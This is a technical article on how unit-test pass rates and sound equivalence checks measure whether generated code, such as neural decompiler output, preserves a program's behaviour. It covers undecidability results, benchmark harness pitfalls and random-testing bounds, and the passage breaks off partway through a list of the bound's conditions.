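# Unit-test pass rates and sound equivalence checks as measures of whether generated code preserves a program's behaviour

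## What it means for generated code to preserve a program's behaviour

Two programs are equivalent if they behave the same way, even if their source code differs. Compiler builders have studied program equivalence for decades because a compiler must turn one program into another without changing what it does. The same problem arises when language models translate code between programming languages, rewrite it to run faster or reconstruct it from compiled software. In each of these tasks, the new code should preserve the behaviour of an existing program, called the reference program.

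No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so people who evaluate generated code use proxies. The usual one is the unit-test pass rate, which is the share of generated programs that pass every test supplied for them. Each unit test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so some incorrect programs pass every test. The alternative is a sound equivalence check, which accepts a generated program only if it is equivalent to the reference but also rejects some correct programs.

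Researchers have used the two proxies side by side in neural decompilation. A compiler turns readable source code into machine code, discarding variable names, comments and much of the type information. A decompiler works backwards from the machine code, and security analysts use decompilers to study malware or to patch old software whose source they do not have. Conventional decompilers follow fixed rules and produce code that is hard to read. A neural decompiler is a machine-learning model that predicts readable source code from a compiled program, and its mistakes can be easy to miss. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) gives the example of a function that should return the best match in a list. The model used a single variable for both the current match and the best one so far, so its version always returns the result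 for the last item. Neural decompilation is a good field for studying equivalence because evaluators compile the test functions themselves and so have the original source as a reference. The prediction should also express the same algorithm as that source, since compilation preserves the algorithm. A check can therefore look for the same computation written differently, and seldom has to recognise two unrelated methods that give the same answers.

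### Every allowed input

Under the common definition, which Dramko and colleagues also start from, functions $f$ and $g$ are equivalent when $f(i) = g(i)$ for every input $i$. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "every", as four small C functions show. They work on 32-bit unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and wrap round to 0 past the maximum.

```c
uint32_t R(uint32_t n) {
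    uint32_t s = 0;
    while (n > 0) { s = s + n; n = n - 1; }
    return s;
}

uint32_t A(uint32_t count) {
    uint32_t total = 0;
    for (; count > 0; count = count - 1) total = total + count;
    return total;
}

uint32_t B(uint32_t n) {
    if (n % 2 == 0) return (n / 2) * (n + 1);
    return n * (n / 2 + 1);
}

uint32_t C(uint32_t n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

The reference program, R, adds up the numbers from n down to 1. Variant A renames R's variables and replaces its `while` loop with a `for` loop, and it is clearly equivalent to R.

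Variant B uses the formula n(n+1)/2, but it halves whichever of n and n+1 is even before it multiplies. B is also equivalent to R on all 4,294,967,296 inputs, even though the running total in R wraps round many times for large n. Wrapping keeps the remainder after division by 2³², so R ends with the remainder of the true sum. B ends with the same remainder because its halving is exact and happens before anything can wrap.

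Variant C writes the same formula in the obvious way, but it is wrong because it multiplies before dividing. At n = 65,536 the product is 4,295,032,832, which is too big for 32 bits and wraps to 65,536, so C returns 32,768 where R returns 2,147,516,416. Below that input C is always right. From 65,536 up, C returns R's answer with the highest bit set to zero, which is an error whenever that bit should be one. This happens on exactly half of all possible inputs, because n(n+1)/2 modulo 2^32 takes each 32-bit value once as n runs through its range. C still gives the right answer at 100,000 and 1,000,000, which are the sort of large values a person would try by hand.

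The same error occurs in more realistic code. Hu, Wang and Leach (2026) open *Revisiting Re-executability* with a function that checks whether a requested range fits inside a buffer. The decompiled candidate adds the offset and length in 32-bit unsigned arithmetic and compares the sum with the buffer's capacity. For some values the sum wraps to 0, and the candidate accepts an out-of-range request that the original rejects. The candidate passes every supplied test, including boundary cases.

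Whether C counts as wrong depends on which inputs are allowed. If every caller of R passes a number below 65,536, C is a good replacement. Real functions nearly always have such restrictions, mostly unwritten. For example, a function that searches a sorted tree is only meant to work on sorted trees, so its behaviour on an unsorted one does not matter.

C leaves a program's behaviour undefined on some inputs. cppreference's *Undefined behavior* gives signed integer overflow as an example, after which the language places no restrictions on what the program does. If the four functions had used signed 32-bit integers, R itself would overflow from n = 65,536 on, where the sum first exceeds 2,147,483,647, so there would be no behaviour to preserve at those inputs.

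Equivalence also depends on how integers are modelled. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) describes an equivalence checker for neural decompilers that can optionally treat machine integers as mathematical integers of unlimited size. The option exists because conventional decompilers often get the width of a variable wrong, and a strict comparison would then reject good predictions over a detail that the compiler introduced. Mathematical integers never wrap, so C is equivalent to R with the option on, but the check can no longer find overflow errors.

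### What counts as behaviour

Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, write these choices into the definition. They compare a source program $P_s$ with a target program $P_t$ under a specification of four parts: the admissible inputs $\mathcal{D}$, the observable behaviour $\mathcal{O}$, the assumptions $\Gamma$ about libraries, files, clocks and other surroundings, and a policy $\tau$ for time-outs. The programs are equivalent when

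$$\forall x \in \mathcal{D}: \; \mathcal{O}([\![P_s]\!]_{\Gamma,\tau}(x)) = \mathcal{O}([\![P_t]\!]_{\Gamma,\tau}(x)).$$

Generated code preserves a program's behaviour if both show the same observable behaviour when run on any admissible input under the same assumptions. The observables are the return value, exceptions, external effects, changes to objects that the caller can reach, and whether the program terminates. The definition also requires evaluators to fix the specification before the comparison, since otherwise anyone could excuse a failed candidate by later ruling out the input it failed on.

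Many C functions return a status code and write their real output to memory through a pointer, so two versions of a function can return the same status but fill an array with different numbers. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on neural decompilation, defines a correct decompilation as one that recompiles to a binary functionally equivalent to the original, so its test harness compares the function's side effects on program state as well as its outputs.

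Intermediate values, however, usually aren't part of the behaviour that must be preserved. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) compares a loop from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set with an optimised version. The original resets two variables at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version resets them at the start of the next one. Between those points, the variables are (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the optimised version. The programs are still equivalent, because both reset the variables before the values affect the output.

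Definitions of a program's behaviour differ on whether the order of output matters. The manual of CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved most of it correct by machine, defines observable behaviour as the trace of all input and output operations and accesses to volatile variables (memory that hardware may read or change), together with whether and how the program terminates. Under this definition, a program that prints "a" and then "b" differs from one that prints "b" and then "a". The *Faultless* checker treats the two as equivalent. Dramko and colleagues chose this because their tool checks one function at a time, cannot determine which of the functions it calls have side effects, and would reject far too much if it assumed that all of them did. This is reasonable for judging decompilers, where a model rarely swaps two print statements, but would be a bad choice for checking a rewrite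 of a network protocol.

A definition of equivalence needs a separate clause for termination. *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) distinguishes six notions of equivalence, several of which differ only in how they treat termination. Two programs are partially equivalent if any two terminating runs on the same input return the same value. If the loop condition in R is changed from `n > 0` to `n >= 0`, the loop never ends, because an unsigned number is never negative. The broken function then has no terminating runs to compare, so it is partially equivalent to R and to every other program. Full equivalence also requires mutual termination, which means that one program terminates on an input if and only if the other does. The paper also defines k-equivalence, which covers only runs in which no loop iterates more than k times and no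 recursion goes deeper than k. Variant C is k-equivalent to R for any k below 65,536.

Most definitions of observable behaviour leave out speed. For the largest input, R runs its loop more than four billion times, while B needs only a handful of operations. CompCert's definition explicitly excludes execution time and memory consumption. The C99 standard, in its clause on *5.1.2.3 Program execution*, sets minimum requirements for volatile objects, data written to files and the dynamics of interactive devices, but not for speed. Compilers routinely use this freedom. Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, wrote a loop much like R, except that it stops one short of the upper limit, and found that the compiler Clang replaced it with the closed formula. Clang multiplies in a 64-bit register, where the product of two 32-bit numbers always fits, so it avoids the error in variant C. Time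 does matter for some programs, such as cryptographic routines, where an attacker can sometimes recover a secret key by measuring how long the routine takes. The definition for those programs has to include time, and B would then no longer be equivalent to R.

From here on, two programs are equivalent if they produce the same observable behaviour on every allowed input. For R and its variants, the observable behaviour is the returned value and whether the program terminates, and every 32-bit unsigned integer is an allowed input. A and B are equivalent to R, but C is not.

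### Soundness and completeness

An equivalence check takes a reference program and a candidate and either accepts the candidate as equivalent or does not. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, defines an analysis as sound if its claim implies the truth, and complete if the truth implies its claim. Here the claim is that the two programs are equivalent, so a sound check accepts only equivalent candidates, and a complete check accepts every equivalent candidate.

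| | Candidate is equivalent | Candidate is not equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| **Check accepts** | correct acceptance | false accept; impossible if the check is sound |
| **Check does not accept** | false reject; impossible if the check is complete | correct rejection |

Suppose a test suite runs each candidate on n = 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 and compares the answers with R's. It accepts A, B and C, but C is a false accept. Suppose another check accepts a candidate only if it performs the same operations as R, connected in the same way. That check accepts A and correctly rejects C, but it also rejects B, which is a false reject. *Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) uses two proxies and describes unit tests as complete but unsound and a comparison of program structure as sound but incomplete.

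When a sound but incomplete check does not accept a candidate, the candidate may still preserve the program's behaviour, so the accurate verdict is "unable to show equivalent". The *Faultless* checker returns this verdict, though its developers shorten it to "nonequivalent" for convenience. Kachroo and colleagues use three verdicts, "equivalent", "inequivalent" and "unclear", the last for cases where the evidence is insufficient. Any verdict other than "equivalent" belongs in the bottom row of the table.

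Neither soundness nor completeness makes a check useful by itself. Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, points out that either one is trivial to get if you give up the other. A check that rejects every program is sound, and one that accepts every program is complete. To judge whether a sound check is useful, one therefore also has to measure how many correct programs it rejects.

In the literature on finding bugs, "soundness" and "completeness" often swap meanings because the claim being checked is "this program has a bug" rather than "this program is fine". As Smaragdakis writes, "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". For example, a test suite is complete and unsound as an equivalence check. As a bug finder, it is sound because each failed test shows a real difference, and incomplete because it misses some differences.

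The exchange is not consistent even within that literature. Among tools that run the program, such as race detectors, "sound" usually means that every warning is a true bug, according to Smaragdakis. Among tools that only read the code, it usually means that the tool catches every bug, and *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, uses the word in that sense. This agrees with the usage here, since a tool that catches every bug can be trusted when it reports none. Meyer gives the example of an analysis that wrongly labels some code as unreachable. The mistake makes the analysis incomplete in a style checker that warns programmers about dead code, but unsound in an optimising compiler that deletes dead code, because the compiler then removes code that the program needs.

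## Why no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs

No equivalence check for programs in general can be sound, complete and certain to finish with an answer. The proof is short and relies on an older result, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts or runs forever.

The halting problem is the question of whether a program ever stops on a given input. An algorithm that decides it must finish with the right answer for every program and input. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that is still going after a billion steps may stop at the next one. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s led to a proof that no such algorithm exists. Suppose that one did, and call it H. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of another program P and uses H to predict whether P stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H's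 answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicted, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

### A reduction from the halting problem

Take any program M together with an input for it, and define two functions on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no upper limit:

$$f(n)=0,\qquad g(n)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M \text{ halts within } n \text{ steps}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

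Both functions always terminate, since a program can compute g(n) by simulating M for at most n steps. If M halts after 500 steps, g returns 0 up to n = 499 and 1 from n = 500 on. If M never halts, g returns 0 for every n. So f and g are equivalent exactly when M never halts.

An algorithm for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M halts, one would write out g for M and use the algorithm to check whether f and g are equivalent. M halts exactly when they are not. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, none can decide equivalence for all programs. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

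The difficulty arises even with simple, well-behaved functions such as f and g. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) uses essentially the same construction to prove that equivalence is undecidable for primitive recursive functions, which are, roughly, those a programmer can write using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory* (Ianovski, Miller and colleagues, 2013) proves the same for functions whose running time grows no faster than the square of the input's length. Each run of such a function is quick and certain to end, but there are infinitely many inputs to run it on.

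### Rice's theorem

An evaluator usually has one reference program and many candidates, and so needs only to decide whether each candidate is equivalent to that reference. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for all candidates either. In its modern form, it states that no algorithm can decide a property of what programs compute unless every program has the property or none does. Equivalence to R, the summing function from the previous section, is therefore undecidable, because variant A has this property and variant C lacks it.

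Let R be any reference program that returns an answer on at least one input. For any program M, we can build a program T that runs M, discards the result, and then does exactly what R does. If M halts, T behaves the same as R on every input, only later. If M never halts, T never returns anything, so it differs from R on at least one input. T is therefore equivalent to R exactly when M halts, so a perfect equivalence check for R alone would solve the halting problem.

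Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. Properties of its text are often easy to decide. For example, one can find out whether a program contains a `while` loop by reading it. An algorithm can also decide whether two programs perform the same operations, connected in the same way, because both texts are finite. A check that compares structure can therefore always give an answer, though it rejects correct programs like B.

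The modern theorem does not hold unchanged for programs that always terminate, and Matos notes that it is false for primitive recursive functions. For example, whether such a function returns 0 on input 0 is a property of its behaviour, and running it once is enough to decide it. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a version for functions defined on every input, but it concerns the whole set of values a function produces, which no single run reveals. Equivalence also depends on every input, and f and g show that it remains undecidable.

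The theorem rules out a single method that decides equivalence for every pair of programs, but a particular pair can still be settled. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and the arithmetic that settled the case of B and R is one of them. Only experiments can measure how often a good method fails on the code that people and language models write.

### Confirming a difference and confirming equivalence

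A simple search can find a difference between two programs that always terminate. It runs both on 0 and compares the results, then on 1, then on 2, and stops at the first mismatch. If the programs differ on any input, the search finds a mismatch in finite time. If they are equivalent, it runs forever without establishing that they are, because no finite number of matching results rules out a later mismatch.

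This search eventually finds a difference whenever two programs differ, but no procedure can confirm equivalence in the same way. Suppose a procedure eventually reported "equivalent" for every equivalent pair and never did so for any other. It could be run alongside the search, alternating one step at a time. Every pair is either equivalent or not, so one of the two would always finish, and together they would decide equivalence, which the reduction has shown to be impossible.

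Equivalence of programs that always terminate is Π⁰₁-complete. Π⁰₁ means that the claim "f and g are equivalent" has the form "for every input, the results match", and a computer can check the match for any single input. "Complete" means that every other question of this form can be translated into this one, which is different from the completeness of a check.

Equivalence cannot always be confirmed for f and g. Programs that may run forever are harder still, because even a difference can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a tester runs R and T on the input 5. R returns 15 at once, and T is still running an hour later. T may never return, or it may be about to return 15. To confirm a difference, the tester would have to show that M never halts, and no general procedure can do that. The slides of the University of Washington's *Lecture 13* describe the same situation for machines that accept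 or reject their inputs. When two machines differ, one accepts some input within a certain time, and the other never accepts it.

Matos proves that equivalence of unrestricted programs is Π⁰₂-complete. Two programs are equivalent if, for every input and every moment by which one program has returned, there is a later moment by which both have returned the same value. Finitely many runs cannot confirm this for every input, and while one program is still running, no finite wait can rule out that it will eventually return the same value as the other. The proof starts from the question of whether a program p halts on every input. If q runs p and then returns 0, then q is equivalent to the constant function 0 exactly when p always halts.

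Equivalence is harder to decide for unrestricted programs than for programs that always terminate, even with a device that answers every halting question correctly. For two programs that always terminate, the device would settle equivalence by answering whether a search for a difference between them ever stops. For unrestricted programs, it would make every difference findable, because it would show whether either program runs forever on a given input. But it could not confirm in every case that no difference exists.

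Evaluators avoid waiting forever by setting a time-out, like the one in Kachroo and colleagues' specification. They then check whether a program returns within ten seconds, which anyone can observe, rather than whether it ever returns. However, a correct but slow program can fail this check.

### What a check has to give up

A check that was sound, complete and always gave an answer would decide equivalence for all programs, which no algorithm can do. Every real check therefore lacks at least one of these properties. A test suite is not sound, a comparison of program structure is not complete, and a search for a proof may end without an answer.

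Dramko and colleagues deliberately gave up completeness in codealign, their equivalence checker for neural decompilers. It matches individual values across two functions, and finding all the equivalent values is also undecidable. They therefore use a narrower relation, in which two values match if the same operation produces them from matching operands under matching conditions. They say designers must also trade off efficiency and applicability. Speed matters to them because evaluating one model can involve thousands of predictions.

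No sound check can confirm every pair of equivalent programs, even with unlimited time. Every sound check misses infinitely many equivalent pairs. If one missed only finitely many, adding a table of those pairs would produce a sound check that accepts every equivalent pair, which is impossible.

Test suites have the opposite weakness, since they can pass a program that is not equivalent to the reference. Let f be the reference program, and let k be the largest input in any finite test suite. If M counts for exactly k + 1 steps and stops, g returns 0 on every tested input and passes the suite, but it is wrong on every input above k. A new test at k + 1 would catch this g, but if M counts for one more step, the new g passes the larger suite and is still wrong.

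In this argument, the test suite is chosen before the wrong program. If the program is chosen first, a single test is enough to reveal its error. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a reliable set of one test, which is an input on which the program fails or, if it never fails, any input. But Howden proved that no algorithm can produce a reliable set for every program.

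*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that if two programs both belong to a known finite set, a finite number of test points can establish whether they are equivalent. For the set containing R, A, B and C, the single input 65,536 is enough, because only C gets it wrong. There are also only finitely many programs of up to 1,000 characters, so some finite suite separates every wrong, always-terminating program within that length from a correct one. But no algorithm can construct such a suite for every length, because running the suite would decide equivalence. Its inputs could also be enormous, since a short program can count to a very large number before it does anything wrong.

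### Decidable cases and their cost

A real computer has finite memory and therefore finitely many possible states, and a program that returns to an earlier state without new input will loop forever. Strictly speaking, this makes equivalence decidable on real machines, but it helps very little because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

Restricting programs to a finite set of inputs is more useful. If both programs always terminate and take one 32-bit argument, a tester can check equivalence by trying all 4,294,967,296 values. Finite inputs alone are not enough, because T also takes a 32-bit argument and no algorithm can decide whether T is equivalent to R. Even when both programs terminate, the time needed depends on the program. Running R as written on every input takes about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ loop iterations, or 292 years at a billion iterations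 per second. A tester who sees from the code that R(n) equals R(n − 1) + n can compute each answer from the previous one and finish in seconds.

Developers of mathematical software do test every input when they can. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal, 2025) reports the true worst error of functions such as the exponential and the sine in the programming language Julia over all 4,278,190,080 finite 32-bit floating-point numbers. The 64-bit format has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ finite numbers, too many to test exhaustively, so the paper's 64-bit figures are only lower bounds on the worst error. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (2026), a paper on the verification tool Stainless, describes a test of rewritten trigonometric functions on every 32-bit number but on only 10 billion random 64-bit ones, about one in 1.8 billion.

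At a billion tests per second, testing every value of one 64-bit argument would take about 585 years, and testing every combination of two such arguments would take about 10²² years. Most functions that a decompiler handles have larger inputs than that, such as strings, arrays or linked structures. A test suite for these functions covers only a small sample of the possible inputs, whether or not their equivalence is decidable in theory.

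Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made this argument about a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken over 10,000 years. A single processor core that does a billion multiplications a second would now need about seven months, but ten more bits of input would raise that to centuries. The circuit would perform only a negligible share of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and that demonstrating correctness requires looking inside the mechanism. His claim about testing is too strong for a 32-bit function that someone has tested on every input, but it holds for nearly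 everything larger.

Analysing a function's structure can make it practical to cover even 2^64 inputs. Designers of mathematical libraries want to know which inputs make a function hardest to round correctly. *GPU-accelerated generation of correctly-rounded elementary functions* (2012) describes an algorithm by Lefèvre that finds these inputs for the exponential function over all double-precision numbers in about five years of processor time. The algorithm avoids trying every number by splitting the domain into small intervals and using polynomial approximations on each. A version for graphics processors ran 53.4 times as fast as Lefèvre's original, which would cut five years to about five weeks.

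Loop-free code on fixed-width integers is decidable as well, as long as it makes no calls to unknown code. Such code always terminates, and a tool can translate each function into a formula about the bits of its input. An SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist, then looks for an input on which the two functions differ. For B and C, it would look for a 32-bit n with B(n) ≠ C(n), such as 65,536. If the solver proves that no such input exists, it has shown that the functions are equivalent without running them on all four billion possible inputs.

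Checking loop-free code can still be slow in the worst case. Any formula built from true-or-false variables can be written as a loop-free function that returns 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. If no assignment of values makes the formula true, this function is equivalent to one that always returns 0; otherwise it is not. Checking equivalence of loop-free code is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be made true (Boolean satisfiability), and on hard instances solvers can take time exponential in the number of bits. Code with loops is harder to put into loop-free form. A tool can copy out a loop's body once for each possible iteration, but for R that means more than four billion copies.

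Equivalence is decidable for finite automata, even though they have infinitely many possible inputs. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one character at a time, has a fixed number of states and no other memory, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. To compare two of them, an algorithm runs both in step and records which pairs of states they can reach together. The automata differ exactly when they can reach a pair in which one accepts and the other rejects. With ten states each, there are at most 100 pairs to examine. A tester who knew only that each automaton had ten states, and could see only whether it accepted each string, could also decide equivalence by trying every string of up to 99 characters. For a two-letter alphabet, that is about 10³⁰ strings.

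## What passing or failing a unit-test suite establishes

Evaluators can rarely check generated code on every input, so they usually run it on a few. A failed test proves that a candidate is not equivalent to the reference if the test meets certain conditions. Passing every test proves only that the two programs agree on the tested inputs, although a suite of random inputs also supports a statistical claim about the untested inputs.

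### From test runs to a pass rate

ExeBench, a collection of 6.56 million C functions from GitHub, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for neural decompilers. *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) describes how its tests work. A generator makes up input values that match the types of a function's parameters, runs the original function on them and records the outputs. To test a decompiler's output, a script compiles the predicted function and links it into a small program that runs it on each input and compares the result with the recorded output. A prediction passes only if it compiles and reproduces every output. The share of predictions that pass is the unit-test pass rate, which Ashok and colleagues call the re-execution rate.

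Benchmarks differ mostly in where the inputs come from. DecompileBench uses a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates large numbers of inputs, and counts a decompiled function as correct if the same fuzzing run gives the same output with it as with the original. *ReCUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) asks a model to rewrite a missing Python file. Its tests were written by a language model that first studied how the rest of the project calls the code, and there are 10,785 of them for 366 files, about 29 per file. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of Python tasks that *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used to study bugs, has about five tests per task.

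Papers also report a second number that is easy to confuse with the pass rate. If program $i$ passes $P_i$ of its $T_i$ tests, the two rates over $N$ programs are

$$\text{strict}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[P_i=T_i],\qquad \text{average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P_i}{T_i}.$$

The strict rate is the share of programs that pass every test, and the average rate is the mean share of tests each program passes. If ten programs each fail one test out of ten, the strict rate is 0% and the average rate is 90%. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) proposed both because the strict rate may hide progress while models still miss corner cases. That is a fair reason to track the average during development. But one failed test refutes equivalence, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten is no more equivalent to the reference than one that passes none.

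The choice of rate can change which system looks better. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, GPT-5 had a strict rate of 37.57% and an average rate of 60.43% when given all the relevant files at once. The smaller GPT-5 Mini, working as an agent with a tool that finds the files calling the missing code, did better on the strict rate (38.78%) but worse on the average rate (58.39%). A paper's "pass rate" could be either one. *OpenClassGen* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2026) defines it as the number of passing tests divided by the total number of tests, so its figure of 0.33 does not show how many of the generated classes passed every test. Here, "unit-test pass rate" always means the strict rate.

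A strict rate also depends on the suite and on the choice of programs. Adding tests can lower the rate but never raise it, so rates from benchmarks with five and twenty-nine tests per program are not directly comparable. Dramko and colleagues note in the *Idioms* paper that ExeBench's developers could generate tests for only about 15.4% of its functions. Ashok and colleagues report that 27.8% of the functions have trivial bodies, with at most two lines of code or a single return statement, and that these functions raise the average.

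### When a failed test proves a difference

A test suite is complete, meaning that it accepts every equivalent program, if four conditions hold:

1. The expected outputs come from running the reference.
2. Execution is deterministic, so a program shows the same behaviour every time it runs on the same input.
3. Every test input is allowed, and no run involves undefined behaviour.
4. The harness compares observable behaviour and demands nothing else.

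Let P be any program equivalent to the reference R, and let x be any test input. Since x is an allowed input, P and R have the same observable behaviour on x. The expected output is what R did on x, and since execution is deterministic, P does the same in the harness. The harness checks nothing else, so P passes the test. The same holds for every test, so P passes the whole suite.

A program that fails a test is therefore not equivalent to R, and the failing input is a counterexample that anyone can rerun. Dramko and colleagues rely on this when they use ExeBench's tests to look for wrong verdicts from their *Faultless* checker. But real suites often break one of the conditions, and can then reject equivalent programs.

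If someone works out the expected outputs by hand and writes 54 instead of 55 for n = 10, R fails its own suite, and so does every program equivalent to it. The usual safeguard is to run the reference through the suite first, as Hong and colleagues did. Some original functions in ExeBench fail the tests supplied with them, so Dramko and colleagues had to leave those functions out. Taking the expected outputs from the candidate would be worse, because any deterministic candidate would then pass.

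**Determinism.** *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) calls a test flaky if it passes at least once and fails at least once in n runs on unchanged code. Common causes are clocks, networks and threads that finish in varying order. Small amounts of flakiness add up under the strict rate. If each of 30 tests fails at random 1% of the time, an equivalent program fails the suite 26% of the time. Running the reference once will rarely expose such a test, since each has a 90% chance of passing all of ten runs. Reading the tests may not help either, because test code often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky, according to *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026). The paper also reports that some benchmarks for flakiness detectors contain shortcuts that inflate the detectors' scores.

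A correct candidate can fail a suite that tests inputs the function was not meant to accept. ExeBench's generator uses the types of a function's parameters but not the unwritten rules about their values. If a function requires a sorted array, the generator may supply an unsorted one, on which two correct binary searches can return different answers because they start from different midpoints. Inputs that trigger undefined behaviour cause the same problem. A suite that tested a signed version of R at n = 65,536, where it overflows, would record whatever one compiled copy returned as the expected output. A candidate that returned something else would fail, even if it agreed with that version wherever its behaviour is defined.

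Ashok and colleagues found about 114,000 ExeBench functions, 1.7% of the total, that are declared to return a value but contain no return statement. One of them adds 5 to each element of an array and then ends. Any caller that reads its return value triggers undefined behaviour, so a harness that compares return values may be comparing arbitrary leftover values. Dramko and colleagues traced one apparent error of the *Faultless* checker to undefined behaviour in ExeBench's harness and test case, and found that the two functions were equivalent.

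The way a test harness calls the candidate can impose requirements that equivalence does not. ExeBench's harness calls a function by its original name, so it rejects a correct function with a different name. It also requires the parameters to be in their original order. On 64-bit Intel processors, integer and floating-point arguments are passed in separate sets of registers, so a function that takes an integer and then a floating-point number can compile to the same machine code as one that takes them in the opposite order. A decompiler given only this code has no way to tell which order is right, and if it picks the wrong one, the harness rejects an otherwise correct function. Whether this is a false reject depends on whether the order of parameters counts as behaviour.

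Faithfully decompiled code can fail a unit test because of an unused parameter. Ashok and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a, b and c but returns a + c. An optimising compiler may drop b, and if the decompiler then reports only two parameters, its output fails a harness that passes three. Ashok and colleagues wrote a new harness that accepts the function with or without the unused parameter.

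Of the tests in ReCUBE, 41.3% check a file's internal logic and private functions. The model is given the original signatures, including those of the private functions, but a rewrite that divided the work between these functions differently could fail the tests even if every outside caller got the right results. Other harnesses accept only one answer where callers would accept several, such as a list in any order. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) excludes such tasks. A one-second time-out on the largest input would also reject A, and R itself, because of their four billion loop iterations, while accepting B.

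A test can be unfair to a decompiler without producing a false reject. A compiler often stores constants such as 74454.235 in a separate part of the compiled file, and ExeBench supplies only the function's instructions. The model has to predict the constant without seeing it, and a wrong value makes its program return wrong sums. The harness correctly rejects that program, but the failure reveals little about the decompiler's skill.

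### What passing says about untested inputs

Suppose the test inputs are independent random draws from some distribution, and the candidate gives a wrong result on a share p of the inputs, weighted by how often the distribution produces them. This share is its failure rate. One test misses the error with probability 1 − p, and n tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

If p is larger than ln(1/δ)/n, the right-hand side is smaller than δ. A tester who sees n passes and no failures can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

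$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n passes is about 3/n. After 300 passes, the bound is about 1%. As a check, a program with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes 300 random tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

Reliability engineers call this zero-failure testing, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as a well-established technique. The number of runs needed rises quickly when failures must be rare. Ray and Thakkar (2026) calculate in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs.

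Random testing works very well against variant C. Each uniformly random input exposes it with probability one half, so twenty of them all miss it about once in a million suites. It works very badly against the following variant, which copies B except on a single input:

```c
uint32_t E(uint32_t n) {
    if (n == 123456789) return 0;
    return B(n);
}
```

The correct answer for the input 123,456,789 is an odd number, so E is wrong for that input only. A suite of twenty uniformly random tests has about a 1 in 215 million chance of catching the error. A tester would need about three billion such tests for a 50% chance of catching it.

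The 1% bound after 300 passes still holds for E, but equivalence requires a failure rate of zero, and no number of random passes can lower the bound to zero. For a 32-bit function, the smallest failure rate above zero is one in 4,294,967,296. Getting the bound below that takes about 12.9 billion random tests, three times as many as it takes to test every input.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that a few hundred random tests are enough in practice because most real defects affect a sizeable part of the input space. C fits this description, but E does not. A language model generated their test inputs, so the bound would apply to the inputs that model tends to write, which may not resemble those a program receives in use.

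The choice of distribution matters just as much for the other variants. Ray and Thakkar model everyday use with a geometric distribution, in which small inputs are much more common than large ones. In their example, only about one draw in 176 is 50 or more, and an input of at least 65,536 has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹⁹⁹, so random testing with this distribution would never expose C. Ordinary users would never notice the error either, but an attacker can choose the input. This makes the faulty buffer check that Hu and colleagues describe dangerous, however rarely its bad inputs occur by chance.

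The bound also has conditions that are easy to violate:

- **Selection.** The confidence level applies to one candidate. If a model produces 100 wrong candidates, each with a failure rate of 1%, and the evaluator keeps any that passes 300 tests, at least one will survive more than 99% of the time. To cover all 100 candidates at once, the tester has to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which raises the bound from 1% to 2.5%.
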